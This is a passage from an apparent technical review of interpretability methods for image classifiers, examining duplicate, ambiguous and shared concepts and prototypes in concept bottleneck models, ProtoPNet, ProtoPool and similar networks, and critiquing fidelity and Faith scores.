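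Similar classes reduce this variety. Almost every picture in CUB shows a bird, and the best examples of a concept often come from one species, so they share many features. Achtibat and colleagues found this with two units that helped a network recognise the northern flicker, a woodpecker. The CUB examples showed whole birds with several features in common. After the researchers added ImageNet photographs to the collection, the examples pointed clearly to a texture of small dots for one unit and a red spot for the other. This remedy takes little extra work and leaves the classifier unchanged.

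The same reasoning counts in favor of the "feathers" concept in TraNCE. Its prototypes came from both eagles and macaws, which made it a shared concept. If they had all shown eagles, the concept could have meant "brown", but including macaws made that reading less likely. Examples from several classes can therefore make a concept clearer, even though they make it less specific to one class.

How a concept is read depends on which examples are shown, as well as how many. Methods usually show the images that activate a concept most, but the concept may not affect the prediction in those images. In the first layer of a network trained on CUB, Achtibat and colleagues found two units that both responded most strongly to green, although one of them helped the network detect yellow. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light. Both units respond to green light, but red suppresses one,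 so it does not respond to yellow, while blue suppresses the other, which still does. The units would look like duplicates if examples were selected by activation, but selecting them by relevance, meaning a unit's contribution to predictions, revealed the difference.

The two criteria also selected different images for the unit that responds to cars and coarse patterns. Its activation was strongest for vegetables and brightly coloured cars, while its relevance was highest for alligators, crocodiles and limousines, most of them grey. A reader might conclude from the first set that the unit detects vivid colours, and from the second that it detects grey.

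### Names that don't match the detector

The name a person gives a concept after looking at its prototypes can be too narrow. CRAFT's main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 misclassified as a shovel. Fel and colleagues attribute the error to two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". The second is relevant to shovels because people often wear ski pants when they clear snow. Since this concept also responded to the spacesuit, a broader name such as "padded trousers" might describe it better.

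Names chosen in advance can be more seriously wrong, because the network may never learn what they describe. *Concept bottleneck models* (CBMs) first predict a list of named attributes, such as "red beak", and then predict the class from those attributes. They are usually tested on CUB, and most researchers use a version that Koh and colleagues prepared in 2020. It keeps 112 of the 312 attributes and replaces the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so if most photographs of a species are labelled "red beak", all of them receive that label.

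The vote was meant to remove errors, but it also pushes the network towards features other than the one named in the label. Suppose 100 photographs show a species with a red beak and a black cap, and the beak is hidden in 20 of them. All 100 have the label "red beak". A detector that uses only the beak gets 80 right. One that uses the cap gets all 100 right, as long as no other species in the data combines a black cap with a different beak. Training therefore favours the cap detector, and the model still labels its output "red beak".

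*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) compares the labels for species with the labels for single photographs. The two agree for only about 82% of the pairs of photograph and attribute, and for only 84% where the people labelling the photographs were certain. They sometimes differ because a part is out of view, or because the vote that sets the species label erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Some of the disagreement also comes from mistakes, because only one person labelled each photograph.

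A detector that reported only what a photograph shows would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. To score much higher, it has to use the rest of the bird to infer traits that the photograph doesn't show. An inferred red beak, for example, is correct for the species, but the explanation suggests that the network detected it in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested which parts of the image the detectors use. In their network, each concept score depends on a small patch of the image, so a score for wing colour could not depend on the whole bird. With species labels, these detectors used the head to score concepts of the body, wings and tail. Limiting each score to a small patch made this error visible but didn't prevent it. In another type of model, which represents each concept by many numbers as well as a score, covering the named part hardly changed the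 concept's score.

The earlier studies they review also suggest that models can predict a concept without seeing the part of the image it refers to. Raman and colleagues hid parts of CUB photographs from two kinds of model, and concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether the hidden part was relevant or not. When Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that a concept refers to, concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value. Jeon's models learn without human labels for the attributes, so species-level attribute labels can't be the only cause.

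A more direct test breaks the link between a trait and its species. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. To do this, they generated a picture of a blue jay together with one of a yellow-crowned bird, keeping the two processes similar at first and then letting them diverge. A question-answering model and human reviewers filtered out the failures. The final set covers 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute.

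When a concept bottleneck model (CBM) was given an artificial picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, it still predicted a blue crown, and its full list of attributes matched the one it had learned for blue jays. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer attributes from the species rather than detecting them in the picture. The artificial pictures may cause some errors, but that would not explain why the model returned the blue jay's list.

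According to Bader and colleagues, Heidemann and colleagues showed in 2023, using simple pictures of artificial birds, that CBMs have difficulty recognising attributes that usually occur together. Such correlations are likely among related species, which tend to share sets of traits. If red beaks and black caps always occur together in the training data, the network cannot learn from the photographs whether the name "red beak" refers to the beak or the cap.

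Labels for single photographs mark a hidden beak as absent, but they contain errors and don't separate a beak from a cap when both are always visible. Bader and colleagues found that models trained on either kind of label failed to detect changed attributes reliably. Training data that included birds with unusual combinations of traits would be more promising. Without such data, a user can still change the trait or cover the part and check whether the score changes. If the score for "red beak" depends on the cap, the explanation should include that fact.

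### Concepts that only the network understands

Akpudo and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous concept may be coherent within the network even though it doesn't make sense to people. If so, splitting it or choosing better pictures could make an explanation look clearer while describing the network less accurately.

Some examples support the idea that a network can use a concept consistently even when its matches look inconsistent to people. A person who expects webbed feet would find the matches for Nauta and colleagues' prototype inconsistent, but they make sense once a test shows that hue is what matters. The idea is harder to assess for a concept that remains unclear, because someone could defend any faulty explanation by claiming that the network uses the concept consistently.

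Removing the concept from the activations would show whether the network uses it. If removing it changes the logits no more than removing a random direction of the same size, the concept is probably a product of the extraction method. A larger change shows that the network uses something in the concept, but doesn't show that the network treats it as a single feature.

To test whether a concept merges separate things, one can split it and compare how its parts affect different classes. If the parts affect every logit in the same way, a single concept correctly describes the last layer's behaviour. If they favour different classes, as the brown and the brightly coloured feathers did, the extraction method has merged two things that the network distinguishes.

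An automated measure could provide further evidence. The C²-score of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues uses DINOv2 to measure whether the regions that activate a concept resemble one another. A concept that scores highly but that people can't interpret would be a good candidate for a regularity that networks detect and people miss. Because DINOv2 is also a network and may share the classifier's biases, the candidate should also be tested with people. They could study examples of the concept, predict how strongly it activates on new photographs and then see the correct answers. If their predictions improve, the concept was learnable and only lacked a name.

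## Duplicate and shared prototypes in networks built to explain themselves

When a method extracts concepts from a finished classifier, a duplicate may come from the extraction rather than the classifier. Prototype networks avoid this uncertainty because they compute their predictions from the concepts they display. Nauta and Seifert (2023) conclude in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that these explanations are faithful by design, except possibly for the pictures that represent the concepts. If such a network lists a bird's neck five times, it adds up five scores for the neck when it makes its prediction. Duplicate and shared concepts still occur in these networks, and they result from training.

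### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) presented ProtoPNet, which many later prototype networks build on. Each concept vector in ProtoPNet matches one training patch, so researchers use "prototype" for both the vector and the patch.

For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the similarity score at the best-matching position in the photograph. The final layer computes each species' logit as a weighted sum of these scores.

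In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of that species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the two contribute about 2.5 to the difference between the species' logits. "Head" is on both species' lists, but a reader who sees both scores can tell which species the head is evidence for.

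ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same convolutional network without prototypes.

### What the training rewards

Training has three stages. In the first, it adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = classification error + *λ*₁ × clustering term + *λ*₂ × separation term

The classification error is high when the network gives the correct species a low probability. During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the weights of the final layer at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the other two terms count:

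clustering term = average over training images of the smallest squared distance from any position in the image to any prototype of its *own* species

separation term = −(average over training images of the smallest squared distance from any position in the image to any prototype of *another* species)

The clustering term draws each image towards a prototype of its own species. The separation term has a minus sign, so it falls as images move away from the prototypes of other species.

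The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest activations from a training photograph of its species, so that people can see it as a patch. The third stage adjusts the final layer's weights and penalises weights between a prototype and other species, which drives most of those weights close to zero.

None of the three terms includes the distance between two prototypes of the same species. For each photograph, the clustering term counts only the nearest prototype of that photograph's species. If one eagle prototype is within a squared distance of 0.1 of some position in every eagle photograph, the term averages at most 0.1 over those photographs, wherever the other nine eagle prototypes are. All ten could therefore be in the same place. The separation term doesn't prevent this, because it compares eagle prototypes only with photographs of other species.

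The classification error can even favour copies. Suppose an eagle head prototype has a similarity of 5 to eagle photographs and 1 to macaw photographs, while a tail prototype has similarities of 3 and 2. With the fixed weights, each point of similarity raises the eagle logit by 1 and lowers the macaw logit by 0.5. This is what each would add as a second prototype:

| Second prototype | Gap in favour of eagle, eagle photograph | Gap in favour of eagle, macaw photograph |
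|---|---|---|
| copy of the head | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| tail | 4.5 | 3 |

The copy helps more with the eagle photograph and does less harm with the macaw photograph. Training doesn't always favour the copy, since a tail prototype would be more useful if the head were hidden in many photographs, but the formula doesn't penalise copies.

The second stage can then turn near-duplicate prototypes into exact duplicates, because two prototypes with the same nearest training patch both become identical to that patch.

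In ProtoPNet, each copy of a prototype keeps its full similarity score, whereas copies in a factorisation divide one score between them. Two copies of an eagle head prototype with a similarity of 5 each therefore contribute 10, so the head counts twice. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, because deleting one copy and adding its weights to those of the other would leave every logit unchanged.

### How many prototypes are duplicates?

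Nauta and colleagues searched for duplicates in a ProtoPNet they had trained on CUB. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which form 45 pairs, so there are 9,000 same-species pairs in all. In 63 of them, the two prototypes were identical, with a distance of zero. Nauta and colleagues also report 93 visually similar pairs, meaning pairs with a distance below 0.15. Their wording doesn't make clear whether these include the 63 identical pairs, so the total is either 93 (1.0% of all same-species pairs) or 156 (1.7%).

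The percentage of similar pairs understates how often a reader would see duplicates. The 93 similar pairs involved 164 prototypes, or about one in twelve. If a species had ten prototypes, two for each of five features, every prototype would have a duplicate, but only 5 of the 45 pairs would count as similar.

Nauta and colleagues also compared the visual properties, such as hue or shape, that the two prototypes in each similar pair depended on. In most pairs, both prototypes depended on similar properties, which suggests that they were redundant, but in a few pairs the properties differed clearly. But if the 93 pairs include the identical ones, about two-thirds of the pairs had to match in this comparison because their two vectors were the same.

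The count also depends on distance in activation space. Nauta and colleagues chose 0.15 as a suitable threshold for visual similarity, but two prototypes can show the same body part and still be further apart than that. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) looks at the patches themselves. In its ProtoPNet, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck. The red-breasted merganser had two neck prototypes and two background prototypes, some of them from the same training photograph. These examples come from a few classes, so they don't show how common such repetition is.

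Chen and colleagues' own examples show this duplication too. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypes all showed the wing, and for a cardinal, all three showed the head. Chen and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that prototypes match the correct body part, but a reader who saw only those three prototypes would learn about only one part of the bird.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes, where they knew which features were available. Each of three classes contained two shapes that appeared in no other class, and ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class. In every class, the two prototypes were similar instead of each showing a different shape. They explain that training did not reward learning the second shape, since the first was enough to identify the class.

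According to *This looks like what? (2025)*, a survey of prototype networks, one reason to consider ProtoPNet interpretable is that its prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Five prototypes that all show a grebe's neck may be meaningful, but they don't represent the whole bird.

### When two species share a part

Suppose eagles and macaws have hooked beaks that the network represents in the same way. An eagle prototype for the beak would be close to a position in every macaw photograph, which would worsen the separation term. During the first stage, the beak would also lower the macaw logit through the weight of −0.5. Chen and colleagues intended this penalty to encourage prototypes that are characteristic of one species.

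Training could reduce the penalty in two ways. It could move the eagle prototype to another part, such as the white head. The explanation would then correctly omit the beak, because the network would no longer use it as evidence for eagle. Or training could change the convolutional layers so that eagle beaks and macaw beaks have different activations. Both lists would still include a hooked beak, but the two vectors would be far apart, so a check based on distance would miss that they show the same feature.

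This follows from the formula, but the evidence for it is indirect. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) report in *ProtoPShare* that ProtoPNet's training places prototypes with similar meanings far apart when they belong to different classes. They show two pairs, one for a bright belly with greyish wings and one for a car's fender. They attribute the distance to the training but do not compare networks trained with and without the separation term.

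A second set of generated scenes comes closer to a test. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues gave each of three classes one shape of its own and two shapes that it shared with the other classes:

| Class | Own shape | Shared shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cube | sphere, cone |
| 1 | cylinder | sphere, icosphere |
| 2 | torus | cone, icosphere |

Some prototypes for class 0 covered parts of a cube and a cone together, prototypes repeated one another, and all the prototypes for one class showed the background, though accuracy was still high. If the separation term reliably moved prototypes to exclusive features, they should have settled on the cube, the cylinder and the torus. However, a patch containing both a cube and a cone occurs only in class 0, so the network may have learned an exclusive feature that a person wouldn't choose. The experiment can't show which part of the training caused these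 results, because it didn't include a comparison network trained without the separation term.

ProtoPNet can also automatically delete shared prototypes after training, meaning those whose nearest training patches come from several classes. Chen and colleagues found that such prototypes usually showed background. But a clear prototype of a beak common to several species would also match patches from several classes, so the rule could delete it too, much as MACE deleted its most widely shared concepts.

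### Letting classes share prototypes

ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes, including those of different classes. Since prototypes with the same meaning may be far apart, Rymarczyk and colleagues compare how they score the training images instead of how close their vectors are. For two prototypes *p* and *q*,

agreement = 1 / sum over training images of (score of *p* − score of *q*)²

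At each step, ProtoPShare merges the small share of prototype pairs with the highest agreement, such as the top 5%. It deletes one prototype in each pair, adds its weights to those of the other, then briefly retrains the final layer. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into one prototype that represents a belly brighter than the wings. At least one species must have had two of these prototypes, so the method can remove duplicates within a class as well as between classes.

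Merging by agreement may still combine prototypes that distinguish two similar species. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. Suppose two prototypes differ by 2 points on the 60 photographs of two sparrow species and agree on all the others. Their squared differences add up to 60 × 4 = 240. Two prototypes that differ by a harmless 0.2 on every photograph have about the same total, 6,000 × 0.04 = 240. ProtoPShare would treat both pairs alike, although merging the first could remove the evidence that separates the sparrows.

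Rymarczyk and colleagues prove that merging leaves a prediction unchanged if the merged vectors are close enough and the gap between the top two logits is large enough. In their formula, each merged prototype adds between 0.69 and 0.81 to the required gap. If ProtoPShare merged five prototypes of the correct species and five of its rival, the gap would have to be at least 6.9, and similar species may well have smaller gaps. The theorem also assumes that the merged vectors are close, but ProtoPShare is designed to merge prototypes that may be far apart.

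Merging prototypes lowered accuracy moderately. ProtoPShare with a ResNet-34 and 400 prototypes reached 74.7% on CUB, while ProtoPNet reached about 79% with four or five times as many. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start, two per species, reached 72.6%.

A year later, *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which makes merging unnecessary because all 200 species share one pool of 202 prototypes, about a tenth of ProtoPNet's 2,000. Each species has ten slots, and each slot starts with an equal probability for every prototype. During training, the probabilities change until one prototype in each slot has a probability close to 1.

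To prevent a species from filling several slots with the same prototype, training adds a penalty for every pair of slots *i* and *j*:

penalty = cosine similarity between the probabilities in slot *i* and those in slot *j*

The total is zero only if no two slots of a species use the same prototype. With a ResNet50 pretrained on a large collection of wildlife photographs, removing this penalty lowered accuracy on CUB from 85.5% to 82.4%, so repeated prototypes appear to waste needed capacity. But because the penalty compares slots rather than the prototype vectors themselves, a species could use two nearly identical vectors without penalty if the pool contained them.

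With a ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB, slightly above the 79.5% that ProtoPNet reached with 1,655 prototypes. TesNet, which requires a class's prototypes to be at right angles to one another, reached 82.7% but used 2,000 prototypes. Sharing prototypes across classes therefore does not have to make a classifier much less accurate, even when the classes are similar.

### What separates classes that share prototypes?

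Rymarczyk and colleagues illustrate sharing with the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which are both mainly yellow. The two species share four prototypes, all related to yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for features of the head and wings. If every prototype has a weight of 1 for its species, the four shared ones add the same amount to both logits. The gap between the logits is then the difference between the total scores of each species' own three prototypes.

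Sharing makes this comparison easier than it is in ProtoPNet, where a reader would have to notice that yellow feathers appear on both species' lists. ProtoPool uses the same prototype for both species, so a program can set the shared prototypes aside. A list sorted by contribution could still put yellow feathers at the top for both warblers, leaving the reader's original question unanswered. Retraining the final layer may also give a shared prototype different weights for the two species, so that its contributions to their scores no longer cancel exactly.

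The warblers also show that sharing prototypes doesn't prevent repetition. Four of the seven prototypes for each species relate to yellow feathers. These four may show different parts of the body, but a reader could take some of them for duplicates.

A class can be distinguishable without having a prototype of its own. Suppose one species uses prototypes A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. Each prototype is shared by two species, but no two species have the same pair. A separates the first species from the second, and B separates it from the third, but neither separates it from both. As with extracted concepts, an explanation therefore has to name the class being compared against.

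The number of classes that use each prototype varied widely. On a dataset of 196 car models, Rymarczyk and colleagues report an average of 2.73 classes per prototype, but some prototypes were each shared by more than thirty. The pool contained 195 prototypes, so the average would be about ten if each class used ten different ones. Many classes must therefore have used far fewer than ten, or the average must count something else.

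They also found that the distribution of these numbers was nearly the same in five training runs. This doesn't establish that the same classes share prototypes in each run, which someone using the network to study similarities between classes would need to know. In ProtoPShare's example of such a similarity, the Audi S5 coupé shared four prototypes with the convertible version and none with an Acura saloon.

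Widely shared prototypes can also make an explanation less informative about the predicted class. In ProtoTree, a network from 2021, each prototype is a yes-or-no question in a decision tree that all classes use. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found less repetition in it than in ProtoPNet, but the first prototypes on the path to "western grebe" had little to do with grebes and instead helped to rule out other branches of the tree. In the generated scenes, ProtoTree reached class 2 after finding that two prototypes were absent, so its explanation showed only what the image lacked.

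### Spreading prototypes over the bird

In March 2025, Zhu, Fan and colleagues returned to separate prototypes for each class and addressed duplicates directly in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They used DINO and DINOv2, two vision transformers that represent object parts well. Vision transformers are networks that divide an image into patches and describe each patch using information from all the others.

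The first stage of the method leaves the transformer unchanged. It removes background patches and groups the remaining patches of each class into a fixed number of clusters, usually three or five. Each patch belongs to one cluster, and all clusters must be roughly the same size. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in its cluster and isn't trained to improve classification, so the classification error can't turn several prototypes into copies of the most useful part.

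The second stage keeps the prototypes fixed and trains an added transformer block. Besides the classification error, it uses a term that draws each patch towards its own prototype and away from the class's other prototypes. ProtoPNet has no such term. When Zhu and colleagues removed it from their method, accuracy stayed at about 91%, but their score for how little the prototypes overlap fell from 97% to 80%. This helps explain why training for accuracy doesn't ensure distinct prototypes.

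Requiring equal clusters is a drawback when species are similar. Suppose an eagle covers 30 patches, of which 25 show plumage and 2 show the white head. With five prototypes, each cluster gets six patches, so plumage has to appear in all five clusters, and the white head has to share a cluster with at least four patches of something else. The method may therefore split a large feature across several prototypes and mix a small one with other features, even when the small one distinguishes the species.

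Zhu and colleagues introduced two scores. The *distinctiveness score* measures whether a class's prototypes mark different places in an image. For each test image, it draws a box of fixed size around the position where each prototype of the correct class is strongest. It divides the overlap of every pair of boxes by the total area they cover, and averages the results:

distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap over all pairs of boxes and all test images

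Prototypes could score well by marking scattered pieces of background, so the *comprehensiveness score* measures how much of the object they cover. It keeps the regions where each prototype's rescaled activation exceeds a threshold and combines them into one area:

comprehensiveness = average over test images of (area shared by the combined regions and the object) / (total area of the two together)

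Zhu and colleagues show comprehensiveness only as curves for different thresholds. Their method scored highest, TesNet scored best among the earlier networks, and ProtoPNet scored very low. They give exact figures for distinctiveness and consistency, an older score for whether a prototype marks the same body part in different images. These are the CUB results with five prototypes per species and one of the DINOv2 networks. EvalProtoPNet is a successor to TesNet that aims for more consistent prototypes.

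| Network | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 1.3% | 88.2% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 72.1% | 67.8% | 90.1% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 29.3% | 89.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5% | 66.4% | 90.8% |

ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, came second in distinctiveness. With three prototypes per species, it beat the new method on two of the three transformers. But its consistency was low, meaning its prototypes often marked different body parts from one image to the next. The new method's lead of about five points in the table is also less certain than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues report 94.5% for the method in one table and 96.7% in another.

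ProtoPNet's 12% measures something different from the count by Nauta and colleagues, in which fewer than 2% of pairs were similar, so the two results may not conflict. Two vectors can be far apart and still match most strongly at the same position, which counts as overlap in the distinctiveness score. The networks also differed. With a transformer, ProtoPNet mostly highlighted scattered background, perhaps because each patch's activations contain information from the whole image. The 12% may therefore be a poor guide to ProtoPNet with the convolutional networks Chen and colleagues designed it for.

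TesNet also shows that prototypes can have different vectors but the same position. Its prototypes are supposed to be at right angles to each other, but its distinctiveness was only 41% with three prototypes per species. Two prototypes at one position might still represent different features, such as the colour and the curve of a beak. Conversely, prototypes for the left and right wing would count as distinct even if a reader saw them as the same feature.

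A repetitive list of prototypes can also get a high distinctiveness score. If five of ten prototypes mark exactly the same neck region and the others don't overlap, only 10 of the 45 pairs overlap and the score is still 78%. Neither score compares classes, so ten well-spread prototypes could all show parts that a similar species also has.

### Measuring whether prototypes separate classes

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, July 2025) presents 22 measures for a broader comparison of designs, 13 of them new to the field, and a software library for applying them. It includes ProtoPNet because each of its prototypes belongs to one class, and ProtoPool and PIP-Net because theirs can belong to several. PIP-Net also has no separate concept vectors. Its scores at each position have a fixed total, so two prototypes can't both respond strongly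 to the same patch.

The comparison includes two datasets of birds and cars, photographs of animals against different backgrounds, and a task in which networks predict animal attributes instead of species. The different backgrounds help reveal prototypes that depend on the surroundings.

Several of the measures are for duplicates, and cover how far apart the prototypes' strongest activations are in an image, how much their active regions overlap, and how much the vectors within a class differ. Schlinge and colleagues use only the five most active prototypes in each image, because an explanation usually shows only a few. This is closer to what a reader sees than a count over all 9,000 pairs.

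Two other measures concern differences between classes. One averages the cosine distance between a class's most active prototypes and all the others, and larger distances count as better. If two species share one of their most active prototypes, it belongs to both species' sets, so the measure never compares it with itself and sharing doesn't directly lower a network's score.

The other measure is the entropy of a prototype's similarity scores over all test images, after the scores are sorted into ten ranges. Lower values count as better. Suppose a prototype scores in the highest range when its feature is present and in the lowest when it isn't. On CUB, its entropy would be about 0.03 if the feature occurs in one species and about 0.42 if it occurs in 30, so a clear feature of 30 species would be rated worse than a clear feature of one. A prototype with the same score for every image would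 have an entropy of zero, the best possible value, although it separates no classes.

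## What the usual quality scores miss

Akpudo and colleagues note that researchers have judged concept extraction methods only on fidelity, which is how closely the rebuilt predictions match the original ones. An explanation can have near-perfect fidelity and still contain duplicate concepts, ambiguous concepts and concepts that count equally towards a rival class.

### What fidelity leaves out

Zhang and colleagues measured ICE's fidelity in two ways. Both start by rebuilding the activations from the concept scores and concept vectors, without the leftover part, and running them through the rest of the classifier. Label agreement is the share of images for which the rebuilt prediction names the same class as the original. The other measure compares logits:

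relative error = sum over images of |original logit − rebuilt logit| / sum over images of |original logit|

A lower error is better. Dividing by the original logits makes the error comparable between networks whose logits differ in size.

Two copies of a concept vector add up to the same activations as one, so a duplicate changes neither measure. The measures also leave out the prototypes and names that a reader sees, so fidelity would stay the same if someone swapped the names "feathers" and "hooked beak" or chose confusing pictures for every concept.

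The relative error is also weak for similar classes because Zhang and colleagues calculated it only for each image's true class. Suppose the concepts for the eagle photograph include feathers and the hooked beak but omit the white head. The rebuilt eagle logit is 7.0 instead of 7.8, an error of about 10%. The rebuilt macaw logit is 6.4 instead of 6.2, so the gap between the two shrinks from 1.6 to 0.6, and the explanation loses more than 60% of the evidence that separates the birds. Applying the same formula to the gap would reveal this loss.

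Label agreement wouldn't reveal it for this photograph, since eagle still has the highest score. Agreement would drop only for photographs that the classifier would call a macaw if it ignored the white head. A user who cares about two similar species could calculate label agreement on the photographs where the two have similar scores, because an average over 1,000 classes hides those cases.

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, even though people found its concepts harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can guarantee perfect fidelity by discarding the classifier's final layers and using the approximation for predictions. With 30 or more concepts, this lowers accuracy by 2% to 5%, and the list of concepts still has the same duplicates and unclear pictures.

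### TraNCE's autoencoder and heatmaps

Akpudo and colleagues designed TraNCE to improve both the extraction and the scoring. They argue that adding up concept vectors, as ICE does, can't capture the relationships among activations when classes look alike, so they use a variational autoencoder, which can represent more complicated ones. For ResNet50, its encoder reduces the 2,048 activations at one position to 1,024 numbers, then 512, then 32 if the user asks for 32 concepts. The decoder reverses these steps.

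TraNCE's encoder produces an average and a variance for each concept instead of a single number. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations, and an added term keeps the concept scores from scattering into isolated groups. It sets negative scores to zero, so its concepts can only be present or absent, as in ICE.

ICE can split the logit exactly because each concept always adds the same vector per unit of score. In a decoder with several non-linear layers, the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Akpudo and colleagues still give each concept a fixed vector, taken from the autoencoder's weights, and estimate its concept weight from how the logit changes along that vector. The contributions in a TraNCE explanation are therefore approximations.

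TraNCE also displays concepts differently. Akpudo and colleagues argue that choosing a threshold for highlighting, as in ICE, introduces human bias. They instead multiply the concept scores by a Bessel function, a smooth wave, and colour the result red for strong activation, blue for moderate and dark grey for weak.

This display seems unlikely to reduce duplicates, despite the claim that it does, because two copies of a feather vector would produce nearly identical heatmaps with any colouring. The formula may also distort a heatmap if the scores are not scaled first. With the simplest Bessel function, a score of 1 becomes 0.77 and a score of 2 becomes 0.45, so the stronger region would look weaker. Between 0 and 1, the formula preserves the order of the scores, and the display is close to an ordinary heatmap without a threshold.

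### The Faith score

Akpudo and colleagues evaluate explanations with a *Faith* score, the average of fidelity and a second measure called coherence:

Faith = (fidelity + coherence) / 2

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Coherentice*, had already added coherence to ICE, arguing that accurate concepts are meaningful only if they are consistently accurate. The measure comes from signal processing, where it describes how steadily two signals vary together at a given frequency. Here the signals are the classifier's predictions and the rebuilt ones. The derivation in the TraNCE paper leads to this ratio at each frequency *s*:

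coherence(*s*) = |*G*₁₂(*s*)|² / (*G*₁₁(*s*) × *G*₂₂(*s*))

*G*₁₁ and *G*₂₂ are the strengths of the two signals at that frequency, and *G*₁₂ measures how much they vary together. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better, which fits the values near 100% that Akpudo and colleagues report.

The paper's fidelity formula doesn't fit its reported values. The formula is the same relative error as in ICE, for which zero is best, but the paper presents values near 98% as good. As written, a perfect explanation would have a fidelity of 0 and a coherence of 1, giving a Faith score, the average of the two, of 50%. An explanation that doubled every prediction would have an error of 1 and a coherence of 1, giving a perfect Faith score. The paper presumably reports one minus the error, which would make the numbers consistent. For example, a fidelity of 97.9% and a coherence of 99.9% average to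 the 98.9% given for the Australian kelpie, a dog breed, in ResNet50.

Even with that correction, the name "coherence" is misleading. The score compares only predictions, not concepts or prototypes, whereas ACE's coherency compares a concept's examples. Coherence also ignores size, so it would still be 1 if every rebuilt prediction were half the original. The frequencies it uses have no obvious meaning for photographs, which have no natural order. The result also depends on how the calculation averages, because any two signals have a coherence of 1 when the spectrum comes from a single unaveraged stretch of data.

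Coherence barely differed between the concept methods. It ranged from 98.0% to 100% for ACE, two versions of ICE, CRAFT and TraNCE across four classes and two networks. The Faith score averages coherence with fidelity, so it mostly halves the differences in fidelity. TraNCE had the highest Faith score in five of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.3 percentage points. PCA, which is linear, beat it for the eagle in ResNet50. These results give little support to the claim that activations require a non-linear method.

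The figures aren't reliable enough to rank methods this close together. Akpudo and colleagues give TraNCE's Faith score for the eagle in InceptionV3 as 96.7%, 98.6% and 99.6% in different places. Their ResNet50 results also appear to contain a copying error, since ACE has exactly the same values for three of the four classes as SHAP, a method that credits input features instead of concepts.

The TraNCE paper's tests also show that Faith can stay high while concepts become unclear. Warping the photographs lowered Faith by less than 5%, but TraNCE could then return ambiguous concepts and misplaced prototypes. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 raised Faith only slightly, so most of the 24 additional concepts did little for the predictions. Some may have been duplicates and others small variations, but Faith doesn't distinguish between them.

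### Counting contrasting concepts

To find out how many of the 32 concepts were useful, Akpudo and colleagues counted those they considered "highly contrasting". They did this for nine ImageNet classes in six networks, which gives 54 counts:

| Class | Contrasting concepts out of 32 | Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Australian kelpie | 17–22 | 95.8–98.2% |
| Chihuahua | 19–22 | 89.8–99.0% |
| Eagle | 18–23 | 93.7–98.7% |
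| Macaw | 18–22 | 92.2–98.8% |
| Tiger cat | 18–22 | 92.2–98.8% |
| Birdhouse | 16–19 | 91.7–97.3% |
| Indigo bunting | 17–24 | 90.8–96.8% |
| Cassette | 15–20 | 91.4–97.7% |
| Sunglasses | 15–20 | 91.2–97.5% |

The counts run from 15 to 24, although the paper's text gives 15 to 21. Akpudo and colleagues describe the remaining concepts as duplicate, ambiguous or complex, "without affecting the *Faith* scores". If so, 8 to 17 of the 32 concepts in every list have these problems, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that such problems are rare.

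The claim about Faith fits the table, where a case with 21 contrasting concepts has the lowest score, 89.8%, and a case with only 15 has 97.5%. But nobody recalculated Faith without the other concepts to see whether the explanation needed them.

The count itself is much weaker evidence. Akpudo and colleagues say they used the standard deviation of the concept weights with a threshold of 0.5. A standard deviation describes a whole set of numbers, so this doesn't explain how they classified each concept. They may have counted a concept as contrasting if its weight was more than half a standard deviation from the average. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 62% would qualify, or just under 20 out of 32. The average of the 54 counts is 19.3. Under that rule, 32 distinct concepts would produce about the same count as a list full of copies.

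A different rule might avoid this coincidence, but weights alone can't identify duplicate or ambiguous concepts. Two copies of a feather vector can both have high weights and count as contrasting, while a clear concept that appears only once can have an average weight and be left out. The weights also come from a single class, so they don't show a contrast with any other class. No one inspected the concepts to check how many were duplicate or ambiguous.

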